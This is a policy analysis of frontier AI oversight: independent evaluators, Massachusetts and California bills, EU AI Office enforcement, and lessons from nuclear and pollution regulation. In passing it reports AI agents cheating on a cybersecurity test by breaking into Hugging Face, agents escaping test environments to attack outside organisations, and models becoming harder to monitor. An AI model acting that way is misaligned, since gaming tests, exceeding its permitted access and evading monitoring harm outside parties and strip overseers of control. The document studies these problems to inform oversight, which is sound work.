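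The Massachusetts Senate wanted a separate check on the models' dangers. Its economic development bill at first proposed only a commission to consider outside audits, among other questions (Massachusetts Senate, *Fact Sheet & Highlights*). Senators then added an audit and evaluation scheme by amendment and passed the bill on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The bill would also authorise $75 million to support AI development and use.

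The amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to hire an outside party for an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The developer would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator to assess its models for each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

The evaluator would examine what the models can do, how someone could misuse them and what safeguards the developer has in place. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that would make other risks harder to control. The developer would have to publish its own risk report at least every 180 days, covering released models and any internal models that are materially more capable. The evaluator would then state whether it disagreed with any claim in the report and whether the redactions were appropriate.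 A developer that did the minimum would publish about two risk reports and undergo about three evaluations a year.

Evaluators could see unredacted documents, use the developer's most capable models and ask questions that the developer must reasonably answer. The developer could require them to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but evaluators who cannot keep test results will struggle to compare them with later ones.

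The evaluator would publish its report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, with redactions for trade secrets and security. For the annual compliance audit, the developer would publish a redacted report and send the same version to the attorney general. The attorney general, who enforces the law, would therefore not automatically receive the full audit.

The argument for frequent evaluation is that AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer weakens a safeguard at a random point in the year, the next audit comes six months later on average if audits are annual, and two months later if they happen every 120 days. Both are too slow for a change that is dangerous from the first day. Brundage and colleagues favour combining periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews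 after new releases or serious incidents.

Ryan reports that Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), it argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders need to see the evidence and report their conclusions. This reasoning also supports a legal duty to use outside evaluators. That duty would make rivals bear costs that Anthropic had chosen to take on, which may have made the proposal more attractive to it.

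OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the dangers legislators fear. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He is right that the Massachusetts evaluations would take more work. If each took six weeks, a developer's staff would spend 18 weeks a year answering evaluators' questions. But developers change their models much more between evaluations than a car changes between inspections.

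The amendment does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would be indirect, for example if the same engineers had to prepare a launch and help the evaluators. A company might also postpone a release to avoid a critical report, although that may mean the evaluation is working as intended.

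OpenAI also argues that states should follow one standard. Inconsistency "just means confusion", Fowler said. Davis Wright Tremaine already regards the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, which Massachusetts would disrupt. But the Massachusetts evaluation would add to the Illinois audit without contradicting it, so a company could do both. Confusion would be a more serious problem if several states demanded evaluations under conflicting criteria.

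Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and the definition of compliance would be uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The amendment's timetable supports this objection. It would start the evaluations on 1 January 2027, but it gives the attorney general a year from the act's effective date to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators' qualifications. Evaluations could therefore begin before those standards are set.

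The evaluators also have a short record. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that are still getting established. If the Massachusetts rule covered five developers, it would require at least 15 evaluations and five compliance audits a year, compared with five audits under the Illinois law. Inexperienced evaluators might miss real dangers or report false ones. Delaying the requirement, as Illinois has done until 2028, would give them time to hire and train. But evaluators also need access to real frontier models to learn the work, and developers may not give them enough unless the law requires it.

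Ryan reported in August that the House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the Senate's AI provisions. Healey had left them out of her version of the bill while her administration was trying to attract AI companies. A six-person conference committee with members from both chambers has been negotiating a compromise. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported on 16 November that little was known about the progress of such talks and that legislators had until 5 January 2027 to finish.

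Neither chamber held a roll-call vote that week (Katzen, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, 2026) or the next (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026), so the bill entered December without a final vote. If legislators use all their remaining time, the proposed start date for evaluations will already have passed.

OpenAI has since said it wants the federal government to handle independent assessments. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Stricter state laws would stay in force even if the act passed, so it might not produce the single standard that OpenAI prefers.

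### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more continuous arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

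Such evaluators could investigate problems that a test before release would miss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argue that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It is less clear whether an evaluator on the premises would have caught it. Apollo Research also have an interest in the answer, since they were preparing to become embedded evaluators.

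Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. How developers choose and pay such evaluators affects their independence, but even a fully independent team can read only a limited amount of material.

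In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the METR team, which he puts at six people, cannot audit a frontier company because keeping up with internal documents would take most of their time. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice. Krell regards the arrangement as a useful pilot and suggests that the number of evaluators should grow with the models' abilities.

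OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, a weaker promise than Altman's.

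Both companies have also negotiated over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the companies sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings without such control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once.

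Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. These terms matter because what a company considers a trade secret may be what outsiders need to know to judge a risk.

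Auditors gain little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

A periodic auditor arrives on a known date and reconstructs what happened from documents and interviews. The company can prepare for the visit, and its staff may have forgotten what happened or discarded evidence by then. An embedded evaluator can watch managers make a decision and ask another question the next day. But an evaluator who works beside the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions and lose the fresh view that a visiting auditor brings.

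Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has maintained permanent oversight of nuclear plants by stationing its own inspectors there. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room and follow up on problems that workers report. Under the commission's regulations, the operator must give them office space and the same immediate access that its regular employees have. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

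Anthropic's promise of employee-like access sounds similar to the access a plant's resident inspectors have, but the agreement is voluntary. A plant operator that shuts out a resident inspector breaks the law and risks its licence. METR has no comparable power over Anthropic and can't order it to stop using a model. Resident inspectors also work from detailed technical requirements for each plant, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

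The commission moves resident inspectors to other sites after some years to keep them from growing too close to a plant's staff. It also sends specialist teams for periodic inspections rather than relying on resident inspectors alone. Even this combination can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant.

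## Fixed rules, adjustable standards and rules developers write themselves

Frontier AI has few detailed technical requirements like those nuclear inspectors use, so legislators must choose how much to fix in the statute and how much to leave to officials, courts or the companies. Their choice determines the regime's rule rigidity, meaning how far its rules fix conduct in advance and how hard they are to change or waive. A rigid rule makes wrongful sanctions less likely because the regulator and the developer can both read the same number or list. It can also make developers keep taking precautions that no longer matter.

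| How the law states the duty | Frontier AI example | What a developer can predict | What goes out of date | What a developer can game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trigger | 10^26 training operations and $500 million of revenue in the state laws | Usually, whether the law covers it | The link between the number and the danger | What counts towards the number |
| Broad standard | "Reasonable care" in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | Little, until courts have ruled | Very little | The evidence of what it knew |
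| Self-written framework | California's SB 53 | Almost everything | Whatever the developer neglects to revise | The promises themselves |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose models | Which measures officials accept | The measures | Which parts it signs |

### Thresholds for compute and revenue

A developer can use a compute threshold to determine whether the law covers its model, usually before training starts, but only if it knows which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several cases where the number alone leaves this unclear: a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, a model used to write training text for another, and a model that keeps learning after customers start using it.

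Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and uses another 0.2 × 10^26 to generate its training text. The model exceeds the state threshold only if the operations used to generate the text count, so a developer near the threshold has a strong incentive to exclude them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by investigating how companies train their models, which would burden both sides without making anyone safer. Two states with the same threshold could also count operations differently, so that only one state's law covers a given model.

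A training-compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger over time. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer after a user asks a question. The threshold doesn't count that extra computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

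Training also becomes more efficient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) put the improvement in algorithms at about 400% a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. Cheaper computing also lets more companies reach 10^26. An unchanged threshold could therefore cover many ordinary models while missing a dangerous one that its developer trained efficiently.

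The EU's threshold is less rigid, since it creates only a presumption and the European Commission can also classify a model based on its capabilities. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) still expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a clear cutoff.

Revenue is easier to check, since companies already keep accounts. The state laws include affiliates' revenue, so splitting a company in two doesn't lower the total. But because only the previous year's revenue counts, a start-up whose revenue jumps from $300 million to $3 billion would escape most of the duties until the following January.

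A law could use dangerous abilities themselves as the trigger for its requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

### Reasonable care

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages if its failure to do so caused such harm.

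A reasonable-care standard needs few amendments. If a better safeguard becomes common, a developer that doesn't use it is no longer taking reasonable care, even though the statute hasn't changed. But developers learn what the standard requires only when a court applies it. Ball points out that most lawsuits over injury or damage end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave few precedents. He also objects that judges and juries without AI expertise would set the first safety standards, in whichever case reached them first.

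Vagueness makes exit more likely because it raises the chance that a regulator or court will punish a developer despite its efforts to comply. In the earlier worked example of a deeper audit, raising that chance from 2% to 5% meant that any fine large enough to deter cheating would also drive the developer out.

A developer would struggle to evade a reasonable care standard on a technicality, but it can influence the evidence used to judge it. If a court asks whether harm was foreseeable, a company that never ran a test may look better than one that ran it, got worrying results and released the model anyway. Where only a few companies build frontier models, they may all skip a precaution and then each cite normal industry practice in their defense.

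### California's self-written frameworks

California adopted SB 53 in 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, rather than imposing a general duty of care. Each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to the digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

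Developers know their own systems best and can revise a framework much faster than legislators can amend a statute. They also have little doubt about what they must do, because they decided it. But requiring developers to keep their own promises favours those that promise less. Suppose one developer pledges to hold back any model that helps a novice build a biological weapon in a specified test, while another pledges to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release models that gave such help in the test, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

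A developer can also weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient. Publishing the rules limits this somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the new version with the old one and with rivals' promises, then press for a better framework. Self-written rules are most useful for showing what companies are willing to do, and legislators can later use that to set a minimum.

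### The European code as a bargain

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but leaves most of the method open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies specific measures. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other interested groups, which gave industry a chance to influence the text. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, after months of negotiation and three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission could not enforce those duties until a year after they took effect.

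The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the policy that developers need under EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this involves less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They have also joined a task force under the Commission's AI Office to discuss guidance and technical developments. The task force first met on 30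 January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would spend $35 million proving compliance in its own way and face a 5% chance of a mistaken $300 million fine. If it followed the code instead, it would spend $20 million on paperwork and face a 2% chance of the same fine. Signing would save it $15 million in costs and $9 million in expected fines, so it should sign unless the code requires extra measures that cost more than $24 million. The same offer makes cheating less risky for a dishonest signatory, because less scrutiny lowers the chance of detection and the fine is smaller if it is caught.

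Most of the leading Western developers signed. On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI, but did not explain the difference between the two counts.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It said at the time that the copyright provisions overreached and that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. According to Bertuzzi,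 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta complained about uncertainty, even though legal certainty was the main benefit the Commission had to offer. A company may reasonably doubt that offer if it expects officials to read the code more broadly than the Act. After refusing to sign, Meta still had the same legal duties under the Act but had given up one accepted way to meet them, so its refusal was not a form of exit. How much this disadvantages Meta depends on how the Commission enforces the Act against non-signatories.

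The Commission let companies sign single chapters, and so obtained safety commitments from xAI that it might have lost with an all-or-nothing code. But this also lets a company leave out the chapters it finds most burdensome. The code is also temporary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes it as a stopgap until European standards bodies produce formal standards for these models.

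### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies that spend enough on AI research. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

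They also argue that some of the worst dangers are not properties of a single model. A thief may steal a valuable training method, or an employee may sabotage the systems that monitor safety. One model may be a capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Neither looks alarming when tested alone, but someone could combine them.

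American law already treats banks and medicines differently for a similar reason. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can suddenly become dangerous if its procedures fail. An AI service that its developer updates every few weeks is more like a bank's product than a drug.

A company-wide duty also avoids arguments over whether an update counts as a "new" model. The developer would report at regular intervals on the abilities and dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and separately on major decisions made between regular reports.

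A developer might try to stay under the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that this would be obvious among so few firms. Relabelling costs may be harder to spot. A company that spends $1.1 billion could classify $200 million as ordinary product development and report only $900 million. Still, financial auditors have far more experience with disputed expenses than anyone has with disputed training operations.

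They admit that they have no very good answer to the worry that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend much less, which their scheme would miss. But they think the leading developers would still need separate oversight.

The state laws identify a developer by its model and revenue, but duties such as incident reporting already concern how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a potentially sensible intermediate step.

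### Licensed private regulators and California's SB 813

Under Ball's other proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to regulate developers, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one of them, obtain a certificate and undergo a yearly audit in exchange for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet a stated standard. People harmed when someone misused its model could then not sue the developer for damages.

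The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a customer uses it to commit fraud. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, because a developer can train its model to refuse a dangerous request, while a telephone company has no similar control over a conversation.

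If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment for misuse, the safe harbour would be worth $100 million a year to it, which would make staying in the territory more attractive. The threat of losing the certificate would also act as a sanction, without a larger fine. But the victims would bear the losses, and a certified developer would have less financial reason to do more than its private regulator asked.

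Private regulators that compete for clients may be tempted to compete on leniency. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. But this threat could be weak because there are so few frontier companies. If four of five developers chose the same regulator, revocation would expose all four to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. The commission might hesitate to do that, and developers that foresaw this could protect themselves by choosing the regulator with the most clients.

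California came close to trying the idea. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a policy organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the state's bill on independent verification. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This protection was weaker than Ball's full safe harbour, but it would have given developers a good reason to take part.

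The act the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the certification system nor the presumption. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations and can later suspend or remove them, for example over conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

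California therefore enacted the private assessors and public supervision from Ball's plan, but not the reward meant to attract developers. An audit might help a developer persuade a jury, but a critical report could presumably help the plaintiff. Developers that already expect a good result are the most likely to volunteer. They may also have to wait, since the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria.

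### What discretion was worth in Gujarat

Whoever writes the rules, a statute can fix a schedule of inspections or let inspectors choose where to look for breaches. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to compare the two approaches.

The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants between 2009 and 2011. In the year before, the plants had averaged about 1.2 inspections each, and around 40% had received fewer than the rules prescribed. The researchers randomly assigned half of the plants to a stricter schedule of about three visits a year. Each of these plants would get one visit in the first quarter and have a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises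 in randomised trials. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a plant belonged to.

The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections but improved compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* reports that, in the final survey, about 60% of pollution readings were within the legal limit at plants that had received neither the stricter schedule nor a reminder letter. The stricter schedule was associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points, too small to rule out chance in that comparison. The letters had no significant effect either.

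The stricter schedule did not appear to drive plants out of business. By the end, 12.3% of the plants with extra inspections had closed or suspended production, compared with 13.5% of the others. This is some evidence against the fear that more inspections cause exit, although a factory is harder to move than an AI service and three visits a year are not a heavy burden.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections achieved so little because they went to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. When inspectors were free to choose, half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers then modeled how the regulator and the plants behaved, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections of plants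 the regulator chose reduced pollution by three times more than the same number of random inspections. That result depends on the model, because the experiment did not compare the two directly.

A frontier AI regulator has little need to choose between companies, because it can visit all five or ten of them. Discretion matters more in choosing what to examine inside each company. Suppose a developer runs 40 internal AI systems, one of them badly monitored, and an auditor has time to examine five. An auditor who picks at random has a 12.5% chance of finding the bad one. If a worried employee can narrow the search to ten systems, the chance rises to 50%. The Gujarat results suggest that evaluators on a fixed schedule, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, should also be free to spend most of their time where the warning signs are worst.

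How well officials use that freedom depends on the information they get. Gujarat's inspectors could compare a chimney sample with a legal limit, but Duflo and colleagues still found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. AI regulators have few such limits, and much of their information comes from the developer, which can steer them towards its better-run systems. Developers may also fear that officials will use their discretion unpredictably. The benefit in Gujarat came largely from picking out the worst offenders among hundreds of plants, and a group of five AI companies may not include a comparable offender. Repeating the experiment with those five would reveal almost nothing about whether discretion helps, because groups of two and three companies are too small to compare.

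## Escalation from dialogue to sanctions

When regulators find a problem, many start gently and get tougher if the company doesn't respond. Fining every breach would soon discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes, but without the threat of penalties, a company could ignore regulators' letters and lose nothing.

### How responsive regulation works

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave this approach its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator begins with persuasion. If the firm doesn't comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. If the firm reforms, the regulator returns to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the wide base.

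The idea draws on tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose cooperation costs a developer $20 million a year, evasion costs nothing until officials notice it, and tougher supervision costs $60 million a year. A developer that evades for one year saves $20 million, then pays an extra $40 million for each year under tougher supervision. Evasion loses money if that supervision lasts more than six months. But if officials take three years to notice, the developer saves $60 million, and they must maintain the tougher supervision for a year and a half to cancel the gain.

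Harrington's lenient and strict groups work on a similar principle. Ayres and Braithwaite add that firms have different motives, and that a regulator who starts with punishment can lose the goodwill of firms that meant to comply. Persuasion also takes fewer resources, which leaves more staff for the difficult cases.

Persuasion works better on a reluctant firm if the firm knows what sanctions may follow. The top sanction has to be severe enough to outweigh any gain from holding out, but it deters little if nobody expects officials to use it. Suppose a developer would have to spend $150 million to fix a safeguard, and removal from the market would cost it $10 billion. Removal would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use its model, so the developer sees only a 1% chance that officials would order it. Its expected loss is $100 million, so it refuses to make the fix. If officials could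 also impose a $400 million penalty, and the developer thought there was a 50% chance they would, its expected loss from the penalty alone would be $200 million, and it would make the fix.

Middle steps also make the threat of the harshest sanctions more believable, because officials can defend a drastic decision more easily after trying everything else. But a regulator can't always escalate one step at a time. If the first serious breach could kill thousands of people, officials need a lawful way to start at or near the harshest sanctions.

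### What the tests of escalation found

The best evidence for escalation comes from the enforcement of American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency designates some repeat offenders as high-priority violators, which exposes them to closer scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency disregarded violators' records when fining them but kept total fines constant. The estimate comes from a model of plants' decisions rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show whether regulators should try persuasion first.

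Steps short of a fine may achieve little by themselves. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. If AI developers respond as the mills did, fining one developer could influence the whole industry, but warning letters alone might have no effect.

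An explicit threat can also backfire. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined American industrial plants that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep the heavy sanction in the background.

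Mascini and van Wijk (2009) found two problems at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, which had adopted a responsive approach. Inspectors disagreed about how to handle the same case, and businesses they visited experienced their style as more punitive than they had intended. A firm that mistakes an offer of help for a threat may hide information.

The Australian Taxation Office, another agency associated with the theory, escalated too abruptly. In the late 1990s it demanded back taxes from about 42,000 investors in tax-avoidance schemes, in some cases for deductions they had claimed six years earlier. By mid-2001 around half were still refusing to settle. *The Role of Trust in Nurturing Compliance* (Murphy, 2004) traced their resistance to a sense that the office had treated them unfairly. Many thought the office had accepted the schemes because it had let the deductions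 pass for years.

### The EU's first year and first requests

The EU's rules for general-purpose models also began with a lenient period, but the Commission announced in advance when it would end. Developers' duties started on 2 August 2025, while the Commission's enforcement powers, including penalties, started a year later. In between, its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. EUbusiness reported that the office promised particularly close help to companies that followed the code of practice.

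The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that she announced the action that weekend.

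The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but under the European Commission's *Article 91*, which covers general-purpose models, a provider "shall supply the information requested". The request must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *Article 91* does not distinguish simple requests from requests by formal decision. Mondaq explains that EU law does make this distinction for some AI systems, as opposed to models, and lets companies leave the simple requests unanswered.

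Ignoring a request can also bring the Act's maximum fine for model developers, according to Mondaq. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that a refusal is enough for a fine. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying before August that such requests "will become mandatory". The first requests were therefore binding, despite their title.

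The first set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second set, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The second set closely follows the logic of responsive regulation, because companies that had stayed out of the voluntary stage now had to answer.

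OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

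On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

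Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem for any scheme that gets tougher after misconduct, because officials can't respond to an incident that neither they nor the developer has noticed. They also can't easily tell a company that honestly missed an incident from one that hid it.

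The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026, or in January if the decision slipped, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg dates the questions about the breaches to October, so there may have been an earlier round. Some press reports had already called the requests an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

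It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

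Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. Either argument could end up in court. The November question about which incidents affected Europe may therefore matter as much to the Commission's legal case as to its understanding of the danger. If a court rejected the case, developers would have less to fear from the later steps, at least for accidents in testing.

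### The steps the AI Office has not used

| Step | Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can demand | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 91 and 93 allow it before formal action | Nothing; the developer takes part voluntarily | Yes, since 2025 |
| Request for information | 91 | Documents and answers | Yes, since 24 August |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Access to the model, including its internals | No |
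| Corrective measures | 93 | Compliance with the Act, or steps to reduce a risk | No |
| Market restriction | 93 | Limits on a model's availability, its withdrawal or its recall | No |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

The Commission doesn't have to work down this list in order. For example, it can fine a company for refusing a request without ever evaluating its model. But an evaluation would often be the natural next step, because Article 92 allows one when a developer's information is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its advisers. The advisers are a panel of 60 independent experts who held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

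The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, says that demands during an evaluation can include access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also make the developer switch off logging of their activity, so that the company can't learn the tests and prepare for them next time. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the Commission could enforce its demands with a fine.

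Finding people to carry out these evaluations may be harder. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify them, but a rival or critic could often question the independence of the experts who know frontier models best.

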